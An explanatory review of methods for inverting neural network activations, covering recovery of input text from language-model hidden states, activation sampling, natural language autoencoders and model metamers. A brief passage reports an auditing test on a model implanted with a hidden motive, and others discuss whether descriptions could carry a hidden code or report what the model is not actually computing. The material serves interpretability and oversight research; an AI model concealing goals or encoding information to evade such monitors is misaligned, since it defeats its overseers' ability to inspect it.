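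Using one colour scale for every heatmap makes their colours comparable, but weak maps may look blank. Giving each map its own scale avoids this, and printing the map's minimum and maximum next to it still shows the difference in strength.

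## Can text be recovered from a language model's hidden states?

Shu's heatmap for GPT-2 shows how a recovered signal spreads over tokens that are already known. Recovering unknown text differs from recovering a picture because text consists of discrete tokens, with nothing halfway between "the" and "a". A reconstructed pixel can be 1% too bright without anyone noticing, but a reconstructed token is either right or wrong.

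A language model first uses a lookup table to convert each token to a vector, called the token's embedding. Tokens are discrete, so a gradient search adjusts their embeddings instead, much as it would adjust pixels. The search must then convert each embedding back into a token, and a small error can lead to the wrong one. Suppose the embeddings are (1.0, 0.2) for "the", (0.9, 0.3) for "a" and (−2, 3) for "zebra". If the true token is "the" and the search stops at (0.94, 0.27), it is less than 0.1 away from the right embedding, but the nearest token is "a". If the true token were "zebra", an error of the same size would still leave "zebra" as the nearest token.

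Discrete tokens also make recovery easier, because the vocabulary is finite and you can run each candidate token through the model to see whether it produces the right hidden state.

### Why different texts give different hidden states

Testing candidates only works if different texts have different hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that they almost surely do. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length, and it makes three main assumptions. The initial weights are random draws from a continuous distribution, training takes a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, and every component of the model is real-analytic. A real-analytic function is very smooth and equals a power series near every point. The functions in modern language models qualify, according to the paper, but the max function in the toy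 unit doesn't, because it has a corner at zero.

The proof starts with two fixed, different texts. The squared distance between their hidden states at the last token is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. One setting of the weights that gives the two texts different hidden states rules out the first case. If the texts differ in their last token, the weights can pass that token's embedding through. If they differ only earlier, an attention head can copy information from the first differing token to the last position.

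A model with a single weight w shows why this works. Suppose it outputs w·x₁ + x₂. The inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) give w + 2 and 2w + 1, which are equal only if w = 1, and a randomly drawn w has zero probability of being exactly 1. The argument fails with the max function, because max(0, w·1) and max(0, w·2) are both zero for every negative w, which could be half of all draws.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that the probability of two texts colliding stays at zero after any finite number of training steps. This is because a gradient step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but almost never flattens it into a set with no volume. The result holds for all pairs of texts at once because there are finitely many texts up to the maximum length.

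Someone could still build a collision on purpose, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. Rounding is a more practical concern. The theorem rules out a distance of exactly zero between two hidden states but sets no minimum distance, so states that differ in theory could become identical when a computer rounds their values.

Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also searched for collisions. They compared the last hidden states of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and counted any distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision. They found no collisions in any model or layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

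They then took the 10 texts with the closest hidden states, added each token in the vocabulary to them in turn, and compared the results. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave over 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. Rounding the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits produced none either. The tests cover a tiny fraction of all possible texts, but the one with added tokens used texts that seemed most likely to collide.

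### Finding one token at a time

The recovery algorithm, SIPIT, works from left to right, because each hidden state doesn't depend on later tokens. The first hidden state therefore determines the first token. Once that token is known, the second hidden state determines the second, and so on.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens, with the values 1 for "the", 2 for "cat" and 4 for "sat". The hidden state at each position is the token's value plus half the previous hidden state. Someone has obtained the hidden states 1 and 2.5 and wants to recover the text.

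| Candidate | Hidden state at position 1 | Hidden state at position 2, after "the" |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 1.5 |
| cat | 2 | 2.5 |
| sat | 4 | 4.5 |

At position 1, only "the" gives 1. The algorithm keeps it and tries all three tokens at position 2. Only "cat" gives 2.5, so the text is "the cat".

The two closest candidates at position 2 are 1 apart, so noise of less than 0.5 can't change the answer. If the observed value were 2.8, "cat" would still be the nearest. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that recovery likewise succeeds in real models if the noise at each position is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

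Recovering a text of T tokens takes at most T × V trials, where V is the vocabulary size. For a 20-token text in GPT-2, whose vocabulary has 50,257 entries, that is about a million trials, whereas testing every possible 20-token text would take 50,257²⁰. SIPIT usually needs far fewer trials than the T × V maximum because it uses derivatives to decide which candidates to try first.

On GPT-2 small, SIPIT recovered all 100 texts exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds for 20 tokens. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour. An earlier gradient method, which looks for prompts with a similar effect, recovered nothing. On each of two larger models with weights rounded to 4 bits, SIPIT recovered every token of 50 shorter texts after testing about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

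Ten of the 100 GPT-2 texts were random strings of tokens. SIPIT therefore doesn't depend on guessing what people are likely to write, unlike the image methods that need a prior.

The reconstruction algorithm needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position in the layer. Under the theorem, the last hidden state is enough to identify the whole text, but with that state alone the algorithm cannot confirm the first token before moving on to the second. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for recovering text from the last state alone to future work.

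### Gradient search on GPT-2

SIPIT checks actual tokens throughout its search. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) studies a search that stays among continuous embeddings until the end. Like SIPIT, the method works from left to right, here using the last-layer hidden states of GPT-2 small. At each position, it adjusts an embedding until the model's hidden state is close to the target. It then runs the tokens with the nearest embeddings through the model, starting with the nearest, and keeps the first one that reproduces the target. If none does, it keeps the nearest one.

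They tested this on texts of 10 tokens, mostly from C4, a collection of web pages:

| Setting | Texts | Maximum search steps | Maximum candidates | Texts recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Wikipedia | 600 | 100 | 10% | 11.1 |
| Fast | C4 | 600 | 100 | 35% | 9.7 |
| Baseline | C4 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% | 15.4 |
| High accuracy | C4 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% | 27.5 |

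Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the rise from 66.9% to 97.5% to the larger number of candidates. But the number of steps also doubled, and a separate test with 2,000 candidates and 2,000 steps gave about 84%, so both changes probably helped. The last stage is also partly a brute-force search, because 10,000 candidates is a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary.

The failures were mostly common words. Of 542 wrong tokens in the baseline run, 417 began with a space, and the most frequent errors included "the", "and", "of" and the comma. These tokens are the hardest to recover this way because their embeddings lie close together, like "the" and "a" in the example above, even though they are the easiest to guess from context. Names, numbers and technical terms have embeddings that lie farther from their neighbors, and the method recovered them almost perfectly. This is worse for privacy than the reverse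 would be, because failing to recover words like "the" doesn't protect anyone. Słowikowski and Majewski suggest that a random password may be easier to recover than ordinary prose.

A wrong token is easy to detect. When the chosen tokens were run through GPT-2, the error for a correct text stayed around 10⁻¹¹. After the first wrong token, the error jumped and kept growing because every later hidden state depends on the mistake. By the end of a text, the errors of correct and incorrect recoveries differed by about ten orders of magnitude, so an attacker could tell which recoveries were correct without seeing the original.

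SIPIT is still the better method if the goal is only to recover the text. It recovered all 100 test texts at 0.65 seconds per token, while the high-accuracy setting recovered 96% of the same texts at 30.6 seconds per token. The slower search is useful mainly for studying where embeddings are close together.

### Sampling texts with similar activations

Exact recovery returns the whole text, including parts that barely affect the activation. To find out what the activation mainly encodes, you can look for other texts that produce nearly the same one and see what they have in common. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, define the set to look at as

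B = {x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}.

Here z is the activation under study, f(x) is the activation that a text x produces at the same place in the network, D measures distance, and ε is a threshold. The set contains the preimages of z and texts whose activations are close to z.

Nobody can list all possible texts, so Huang and colleagues train a decoder, a small language model that receives an activation and writes texts likely to have produced it. To vary the samples, they add noise to the activation and make the decoder's word choices more random. They then run every sample through the original network and measure how far the resulting activation is from z, so a bad guess by the decoder can't end up in the set. The decoder could still miss a whole group of texts that belong there, so they list all the inputs in one case study and write counterexamples by hand in others.

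One of their networks counts letters. It reads a string such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:" and has to answer 8, because "v" occurs eight times before the bar. The network has two layers, each with an attention part and an MLP, which processes each position separately. It gets 99.5% of test strings right.

Huang and colleagues took a string in which the letter to count was "g", which occurred three times. They sampled strings with similar activations at three places, with a threshold of 10% of the activation's length:

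| Place in the network | What the similar strings share | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, at the letter after the bar, before the MLP | The letter is "g" | The count can be 3 or 4 |
| The same position, after the MLP | The letter is "g" and the count is 3 | The rest of the string |
| Layer 2, at the colon | The count is 3 | The letter, which can be "c" or "m" |

Before the MLP, some strings with four g's were closer to the target than some with three. The MLP moved the two groups apart, which made the count easier for later parts of the network to read. The second layer then copied the count to the colon and dropped most of the information about the letter, which the network no longer needed for its answer.

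The samples only suggest this explanation, so Huang and colleagues tested it with an intervention. They changed one letter of the string, recorded the attention outputs, and inserted them into a run on the original string. Replacing the first layer's output at the letter after the bar accounted for the whole change in the answer, and also replacing the second layer's output at the colon had almost no further effect. When they replaced the output at the colon first, that alone accounted for the whole change. The count therefore travels from the letter to the colon and then to the answer, as the samples suggested.

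The same method explained the mistakes of a network that adds three-digit numbers. When this network predicts the first digit of the answer, its activations contain the hundreds digits and whether the tens digits add up to 10 or more, but they don't consistently contain the carry from the ones. In 362 + 439, the tens digits add up to only 9, but the carry from the ones makes 10, so the answer starts with 8 instead of 7. Huang and colleagues found that the missing information about this carry accounted for all the network's errors.

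A larger threshold ε lets in texts that have less in common, which makes the activation appear to encode less. Huang and colleagues adjusted ε until the samples showed coherent concepts, which makes it somewhat easier to find the concept one expects. The interventions are a useful check because they don't depend on ε.

### From examples to measurements

Huang and colleagues' largest network had 1.5 billion parameters, and they read the samples by eye. *InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) extended the approach to models with up to 7 billion parameters and replaced the reading with a score called the feature consistency rate, the share of sampled texts that have the same feature as the original. If 9 of 10 samples for the letter-counting string have a count of 3, the rate for the count is 0.9.

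The match rate has to be compared with chance. A feature with two equally common values will match half the time by chance, and a count with nine possible values will match about 11% of the time. A rate of 0.5 would therefore be strong evidence for the count but no evidence for the two-valued feature.

Luo and colleagues' decoder is a GPT-2 with extra layers that feed in the activation. They add noise to the activations during training because otherwise the decoder memorises which text belongs to which activation and returns only the original text. On a GPT-2 task that both groups studied, an average of 3.5% of the decoder's samples fell outside the threshold, compared with 10.2% for InversionView. For the hardest part of the network, the figures were 31.7% and 60.5%.

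They used the score to study prompts that give a few example translations and then a new word to translate. In Gemma 2 2B, the attention outputs of the first 13 or so layers consistently encoded neither the task nor the new word. The task, such as English to French, appeared around layer 13, and the new word only around layer 16. This fits an earlier finding that copying an activation from certain middle layers into another prompt can make the model perform the same task on a different word. An activation copied from a later layer also carries over the original answer. Luo and colleagues suggest that the middle layers work because they already contain the task but not yet the word.

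InverseScope works reliably only on texts of a few dozen tokens. It samples from a narrow range of texts, such as translation prompts built from a template, so it can't reveal a feature that the template never varies. Someone also has to think of a feature before the method can score it.

### Describing an activation in words

Natural language autoencoders skip the sampled texts and produce a description of the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two modified copies of the language model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where a token's embedding would normally go and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and outputs an activation. Training lowers the squared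 distance between the two activations:

‖h − R(z)‖², where z is the verbalizer's description of h.

In this set-up, a description of an activation only has to let the reconstructor recover that activation. It doesn't have to match the correct description, which nobody knows.

Words are discrete, so back-propagation can't carry the error through the description to the verbalizer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with lower reconstruction error more likely. Without preparation, the verbalizer produces nonsense, so they first train both copies on summaries of texts written by Claude, Anthropic's model. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer's writing close to this starting style, because garbled text that only the reconstructor can decode would satisfy the objective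 just as well.

The score is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstructions capture. Always returning the average activation scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The initial training reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning rather than in a hidden code.

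In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit and related words in the description to make it about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. In about half of the attempts, the model then ended the second line with a word such as "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

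The method has also helped researchers find problems they had not thought to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In a separate test, Anthropic gave an automated auditor a model with an implanted hidden motive. The auditor identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them.

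The descriptions also contain many false statements. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, but only 28% of those about names and 24% of those about details. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming anything important by other means.

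### Does the description come from the activation?

Readers can check a claim about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for a claim about what the model is thinking. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can add conclusions from its own reasoning. Suppose an activation records that the text asks for 12 × 12, but the model hasn't worked out the product. The verbalizer can work it out and write that the model is thinking of 144. Training does little to discourage this addition, because the description also contains the question, so the reconstructor may still return the right activation.

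Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but speculate that the verbalizer has less scope for such reasoning than a model that reads the whole text, because it receives only one activation. The injectivity theorem weakens this argument, since the hidden state at one token in principle identifies all the text up to that point. The verbalizer's many wrong details suggest that it recovers something closer to the gist, but the gist of a question may be enough to answer it.

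*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a study by Li and others (not the groups cited earlier) which found that verbalizers often report their own knowledge instead of the studied model's. The study also showed that a reader could solve existing tests of verbalizers using only the text of the conversation. A good score on such a test therefore can't show that the verbalizer read anything from the activation beyond that text.

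*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that the reconstruction objective does little to keep descriptions true. It trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's normal summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The first captured 70% of the variation in activations and the second 68%. Training on reconstruction reduced the share of the first one's claims that were plausible from 21% to 7.6%. After training, only 0.7% of the second one's claims were plausible.

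The false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain most of the result. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which is about the last word, reached 67%. The reconstructor can evidently rely mostly on a small part of the description, so the rest can be wrong without much effect on the reconstruction. The exact rates probably don't generalize, because the model and training set were both small and Opus 4.6's descriptions are much more accurate.

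Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a false description can still identify an activation. If the verbalizer always wrote "teapot" for activations about zebras, the reconstructor could learn that code and still reconstruct the activations. They consider interventions a stronger test, because the model's behaviour can contradict the explanation.

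But the verbalizer's own reasoning can't easily explain everything. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbalizers had learned only from the models as they were before the secret was added, yet their descriptions included the word at 14% to 27% of positions. They couldn't have copied it from the text or remembered it from training. They could still have guessed it from the hints, especially since the secret words were common ones like "moon", "ship" and "snow".

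### Proposed remedies

Researchers have trained models called activation oracles to answer specific questions about activations. But the question gives the model a cue it can guess from. If you ask whether an activation represents the user as Russian, the model can give a plausible "yes" without reading the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these models' false answers were harder to spot than those of a verbalizer, which gets no such cue.

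Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, use one model to reconstruct the source text from the activation and a second model, which never sees the activation, to answer questions about that text. Readers can check whether the reconstructed text supports the answer. Their approach recovered the gist of texts up to 17.1 percentage points better than the strongest earlier method, and details up to 9.3 points better. In the 12 × 12 example, it would be clear that the second model had done the multiplication. However, reconstructing the source text can't reveal a product that the model under study had computed but that wasn't in the text.

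In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) kept the original design but rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones, as judged by another language model. They did this only for the last 50 rounds of training because doing it for longer made the descriptions vague. Accuracy improved substantially. However, the judge can only check claims against the text, so the reward doesn't directly test claims about the model's reasoning.

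They also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions, since a single activation may lack the relevant information. This improved results on several of their tests, but it also gave the verbalizer more material to reason from.

One of those tests addresses the objection more directly. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B about properties such as a writer's native language or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text itself. The activations may contain information that the model doesn't use when asked about the text directly. But the test doesn't rule out that the verbalizer became better at inferring these properties during its training.

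All of Bazzani and Mossing's test scores rose in the first 100 rounds of training. By round 500, reconstruction was still improving, but the descriptions had become less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer. Bazzani and Mossing point out that repeating the original text word for word would also satisfy the training objective. A verbalizer that did this would be performing text inversion, and its output would contain nothing about the model's reasoning that a reader couldn't get from the original text.

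*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes changing the model under study instead of the verbalizer. It suggests training the model so that a simple linear decoder can read information from its activations, then checking each claim in a description separately. A linear decoder can't compute 12 × 12 itself, so it is a more independent check than another language model. The results apply only to models trained in this way, as with adversarially trained image classifiers.

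## What does a successful reconstruction show about what the layer encodes?

A faithful reconstruction shows that a layer's activations contain the information needed to recover the input, as long as the prior didn't supply it. The rest of the network might not use that information, though. Suppose a layer has two units that output x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the only unit in the next layer gives them weights of 1 and 0. If the activations are (3, 1), the input must have been (2, 1). The input (1, 2) gives activations of (3, −1), but the network outputs 3 for both inputs because the second activation has a weight of zero.

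Shu inverted the patch vectors at layer 14 of a vision transformer and produced pictures, although setting any of those vectors to zero had no effect on the label. To test whether a network uses some information, researchers have to intervene, as Huang and colleagues did when they replaced activations in the letter-counting network and measured the effect on its answer.

Missing information supports a firmer conclusion, because in a plain chain of layers, information that is gone from one layer can't affect the output. As Feather and colleagues point out, no later layer in such a chain can distinguish two inputs that give the same activations at an earlier one. But a failed reconstruction doesn't prove that the information is gone, because the search or the decoder may have missed it.

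### Layers that contain the whole input

If a layer is injective, a good enough method can recover the network's whole input from it. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that this is almost surely true of the hidden states in standard decoder-only transformers, so the possibility of recovery doesn't distinguish an early layer of such a model from a late one, or either from a layer that copies its input. Layers can still differ in how much work recovery takes, how simple the decoder can be, and how much noise recovery tolerates.

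The product of two primes determines both of them, but finding them from the product takes far longer than multiplying them. Similarly, the last hidden state of a text in principle identifies the whole text, but SIPIT needs all the hidden states to recover it efficiently. The amount of computation required reflects only the best method so far, and a better algorithm could reduce it without any change to the layer.

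When a simple decoder succeeds, it also reveals something about the format of the information. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 1 or −1, and the task is to tell whether they match. The two numbers determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them is high for both matching pairs and low for both mismatched ones. Suppose a second layer also outputs the product x₁x₂, which is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. A powerful decoder can recover the answer from either layer, but a linear decoder, which only computes weighted sums, can recover it only from the second. Each unit in a network also starts by computing a weighted sum, so a single unit in the next layer could use whatever a linear decoder can read. Testing whether any unit does so again requires interventions.

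A convenient format also explains how a network can give the same answer to varied inputs without discarding the differences between them. In a speech-recognition network, for example, one direction in the activations could represent the word and a perpendicular direction the speaker. A unit that responds only to the first direction would respond the same way to a word whoever spoke it, and the speaker's identity could still be recovered from the activations. Feather and colleagues suggest that the brain may work like this.

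### How far can activations move before the input is lost?

Onoo and colleagues studied tolerance to noise by adding random numbers to a layer's activations before inverting them. Their measure, called representation size, is the largest shift after which inversion still recovers the input:

r = max { d(h, f(x)) : inverting h gives back x, within a tolerance }

Here f(x) is the original activation vector, h is a shifted one, and d is the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two vectors. Identical patterns have a distance of 0 and uncorrelated ones a distance of 1. For images, the tolerance is a correlation distance of 0.1 between the pixels of the reconstruction and those of the original. For text, up to 30% of the tokens can be wrong. The measure can distinguish layers even when all of them are injective, because being able to recover the input exactly from the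 original activations doesn't determine how well it can be recovered from shifted ones.

To produce a shift of a chosen size c, they set the variance of the noise to

σ² ≈ Var(f(x)) × (1/(1 − c)² − 1).

For c = 0.7, the factor is about 10, so the standard deviation of the noise is more than three times that of the activations. The experiments used ten levels of noise, from 0.1 to 0.99, on 64 photographs from ImageNet and 64 texts from the web. The vision models included VGG19, CLIP and DINOv2, and the language models came from the BERT, GPT-2 and OPT families.

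In the lower layers of VGG19, inversion recovered images to within 0.1 even after a shift of 0.7. The table gives the average representation size for the first layer in each of VGG19's five convolutional stages, along with how many numbers the layer outputs for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels:

| Place where the noise was added | Numbers per photograph | Representation size |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, without a network | 150,528 | 0.32 |
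| Stage 1 | 3,211,264 | 0.81 |
| Stage 2 | 1,605,632 | 0.78 |
| Stage 3 | 802,816 | 0.73 |
| Stage 4 | 401,408 | 0.40 |
| Stage 5 | 100,352 | 0.11 |

The pixel row is a control. The inversions used the untrained generator of the deep image prior, which removes some noise by itself, so Onoo and colleagues also gave the generator noisy photographs directly, without the network under study. The generator tolerated a shift of only 0.32, so it can't account for the much higher values in the first three stages.

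Onoo and colleagues attribute these values mainly to redundancy. If 100 units all store the same number and each receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 3.2, averaging them reduces the noise to 0.32. VGG19's first layer outputs about 21 numbers for every number in the photograph, which allows a lot of such averaging. Across the vision models, layers with more activations tended to have larger representation sizes, although the trend weakened in the higher layers. A large representation size may therefore show only that a layer has many units.

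Even when the representation size is 0.7, a shift smaller than 0.7 can make a photograph unrecoverable. If two photographs have uncorrelated activations with the same variance, the average of those activations has a correlation of 0.71 with each, so it is 0.29 away from both. Inversion can't return both photographs from the same vector, so at least one of them is lost after a shift of 0.29. Random noise is easier to tolerate because most of it falls in directions that don't correspond to any change in the picture.

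Two smaller comparisons are harder to interpret. Eight photographs that VGG19 classified correctly had larger representation sizes than eight it misclassified, particularly in the later layers. Four pure-noise images had a size of zero at every layer. Onoo and colleagues take these results as a sign that the measure reflects how well the network has learned to handle an image. But the untrained generator fits noise much more slowly than photographs, so the zeros may come partly from the inversion method.

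### Noise in language models

To reconstruct text, Onoo and colleagues adjusted a probability for every word in the vocabulary at each position, then chose the most probable word. They recovered the text almost perfectly from the lower layers of BERT and OPT-350m, a small OPT model, after shifts of up to 0.7. Recovery was considerably worse for GPT-2 and some other OPT models, though still better than chance at most noise levels. Unlike in the vision models, the length of the activation vector didn't predict how well recovery worked.

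The percentages of wrong tokens for one text, a news item about a snowboarding contest, show how tolerance falls with depth in BERT:

| BERT layer | No noise | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 0.4 | Shift of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 57% |
| 3 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 96% |
| 6 | 1% | 2% | 6% | 100% |
| 9 | 15% | 6% | 28% | 100% |

At layer 9, the reconstruction had more mistakes without noise than with a small amount of it. Random noise can't add information about the text, so the search must have missed tokens that the activations encoded. The poor results for GPT-2 are probably also due at least partly to the search, since SIPIT recovered every test text from GPT-2 small. With CLIP, the image search often returned a single uniform colour. Representation size therefore depends on both the layer and the search, so a low value could be due to either or both.

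The measure is also slow to compute. A single photograph took about 20 minutes on a graphics processor, for one layer of VGG19 and ten noise levels.

### Pictures that match the activations but look wrong

In research on human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. Feather, Durango and colleagues applied the idea to networks in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019). A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations at some layer as a natural image or sound. The pictures that people could hardly identify in the 2023 study by Feather and colleagues were model metamers.

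That study used 400 photographs. Participants saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, then a noise pattern, and then chose one of the 16 categories. They identified the original photographs correctly about 89% of the time in the laboratory and at least as often online. In most networks, metamers from the early layers were fully recognisable and looked much like the originals. Recognition declined in deeper layers towards the 6% expected from guessing.

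Training on labels doesn't explain the decline, because self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, gave similar results. Networks trained on altered photographs to reduce their reliance on texture did too. Two speech networks showed the same pattern when people tried to identify a word from 793 options.

These results are compatible with those from the trained decoders, which recovered colours and rough positions from late layers. A decoder learns only from the activations of photographs, so it only has to tell photographs apart. If you gave it the activations of a metamer that looks like noise, it would output something close to the matching photograph. Late-layer activations can therefore differ clearly between photographs but be nearly the same for a photograph and certain kinds of noise. A good reconstruction from a decoder shows what the activations determine about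 the input, assuming the input was a photograph.

Other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers too. Across 219 layers from many vision networks, other networks generally recognised the same metamers that people did. Most of the invariances behind the unrecognisable metamers are therefore specific to one network and aren't needed for recognising objects.

Recognisable metamers are weaker evidence, because a layer that copied its input would pass the test perfectly. The early layers may score highly only because they discard very little.

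The test also can't find differences that people overlook but a network responds to. *MAME* (2025) looks for these by changing an image along directions in a network's activations and measuring how large the change must be before people notice it. People were less sensitive to changes based on the first convolutional layer than to those based on later ones. So an early layer can preserve a picture almost completely and still differ from human vision in which changes it responds to most strongly. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends metamers beyond images and sounds to networks whose inputs are sets of linked points.

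### Networks that invert to recognisable pictures

The adversarially trained networks that Engstrom and colleagues inverted in 2019 gave recognisable pictures without an image prior. Their training chose the weights θ to minimise

E [ max L(θ; x + δ, y) ], where the maximum is over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here L is the classification error on image x with label y, and ε limits the size of the change. Engstrom and colleagues describe this as building a prior into the network rather than into the search, since it trains the network to ignore small changes that people also ignore.

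Suppose an activation equals s + 50n, where s is the strength of a visible shape and n is the strength of a faint pattern. The smallest change that raises the activation by 10 increases n by 0.2 and barely changes s, so the picture looks unchanged. If adversarial training reduces the weight on n from 50 to 0.1, the smallest change increases s by 9.9, and the shape becomes clearly visible.

Engstrom and colleagues also blended the activations that two photographs produced in such a network and reconstructed images from the blends. The images changed plausibly from one photograph to the other, without the double-exposure effect that blending pixels produces.

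In 2023, Feather and colleagues found that people recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks much more easily than those from ordinary networks, but metamers from the late layers of the adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones didn't help. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the ones that resisted attacks better didn't have significantly more recognisable metamers. Adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's smoothness penalty to the search helped less than adversarial training did, and it tended to make the activations match less closely.

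By 2021, some inversions had suggested that late layers have human-like invariances, and others had suggested the opposite. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, traced much of the disagreement to what the search minimised. They inverted the same networks in three ways: with no prior, with a prior for natural-looking pictures, and with a term that favoured pictures that looked different from the original.

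They first asked people whether each picture made without a prior looked more like the original or the random starting image. For ResNet50, people chose the original 99.5% of the time with adversarial training and 5.3% of the time without it. This test is easier than naming an object, because the picture only has to look more like the original than like the starting image, so the result is compatible with the lower recognition that Feather and colleagues found.

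To compare all three searches, Nanda and colleagues replaced the participants with LPIPS, the automatic measure of perceptual similarity. The table shows how often LPIPS judged the picture to be closer to the original than to the starting noise:

| Network | No prior | Natural-looking prior | Reward for looking different |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, adversarially trained | 42.0% | 46.8% | 0.3% |
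| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 51.0% | 45.8% | 14.0% |
| VGG16, adversarially trained | 55.5% | 55.5% | 11.0% |
| ResNet18, ordinary | 0% | 17.0% | 0% |
| ResNet50, ordinary | 0% | 16.3% | 0% |
| VGG16, ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows that even adversarially trained networks have unrecognisable preimages, or inputs very close to preimages, but an ordinary search usually doesn't find them. A recognisable inversion is therefore evidence about which preimages are easy to reach from noise, and doesn't show that all preimages look alike.

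The exact percentages are less reliable. The ResNet50 pictures scored about 54% under LPIPS, although people matched them 99.5% of the time. The third search also used LPIPS to measure difference, so it may partly have found pictures that LPIPS rates as more different than they look. In the published examples, however, the pictures look nothing like the originals. Nanda and colleagues recommend the search without a prior for comparing networks, because the natural-looking prior makes ordinary networks seem more human-like and the reward for difference brings almost every network's score close to zero.

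Matching several networks at once is another way to rule out unrecognisable pictures. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) confirmed that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable. They then adjusted one picture to match the activations of three or four networks, switching networks every ten steps. Noise that matches one network's activations usually doesn't match the others', much as a second unit narrowed the possible inputs in the toy layer. For groups of convolutional networks, the late-layer pictures became recognisable. On average, other networks labelled 42% of late-layer pictures correctly, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments.

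Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking pictures that other networks often failed to recognise, so a natural appearance doesn't guarantee the right content. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with networks rather than people. Their pictures reflect what a group of networks has in common, so they can't show what any one network in the group encodes.

### Looking for planned moves in a chess network

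Researchers can also use a decoder to look for information other than the input. In one small experiment, they looked for future positions that a chess network might compute when selecting a move. If the network plans ahead, it might store those positions in the same format as the current board, and a decoder trained to reconstruct the current board could then reconstruct them too.

The researchers first tried the idea on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. They trained a network to predict how many cells would be alive after a few steps and trained a decoder to reconstruct the starting grid. When they applied the decoder to the network's later internal states, its outputs had an average correlation of 0.73 to 0.93 with the true later grids, depending on the set-up, although it had never received those grids as training targets. However, the network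 used the same weights at every step, and its training encouraged it to keep the same format throughout. The researchers also rewarded the decoder for producing realistic grids, because otherwise many cells came out halfway between alive and dead.

The chess experiment used a trained AlphaZero-type network, which learns by playing against itself, and left its weights unchanged. The decoder learned to reconstruct the current board from the first convolutional layer, and the board after the predicted move from the last layer before the outputs. When applied to the layers in between, it often produced what looked like the current board with pieces added or removed at random. A few layers gave legal queen moves, but not consistently, and the reward for realistic boards made no noticeable difference.

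One possible explanation is that the network chooses moves without examining future positions. Or it may examine them but store them in a format the decoder hadn't learned. The researchers thought networks probably plan in more abstract terms, such as attacking on the king's side, in which case there may be no complete board to recover. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knew of a middle layer containing a planned position on which to test the decoder. The Game of Life test had such a check, since the rules determine every later grid.

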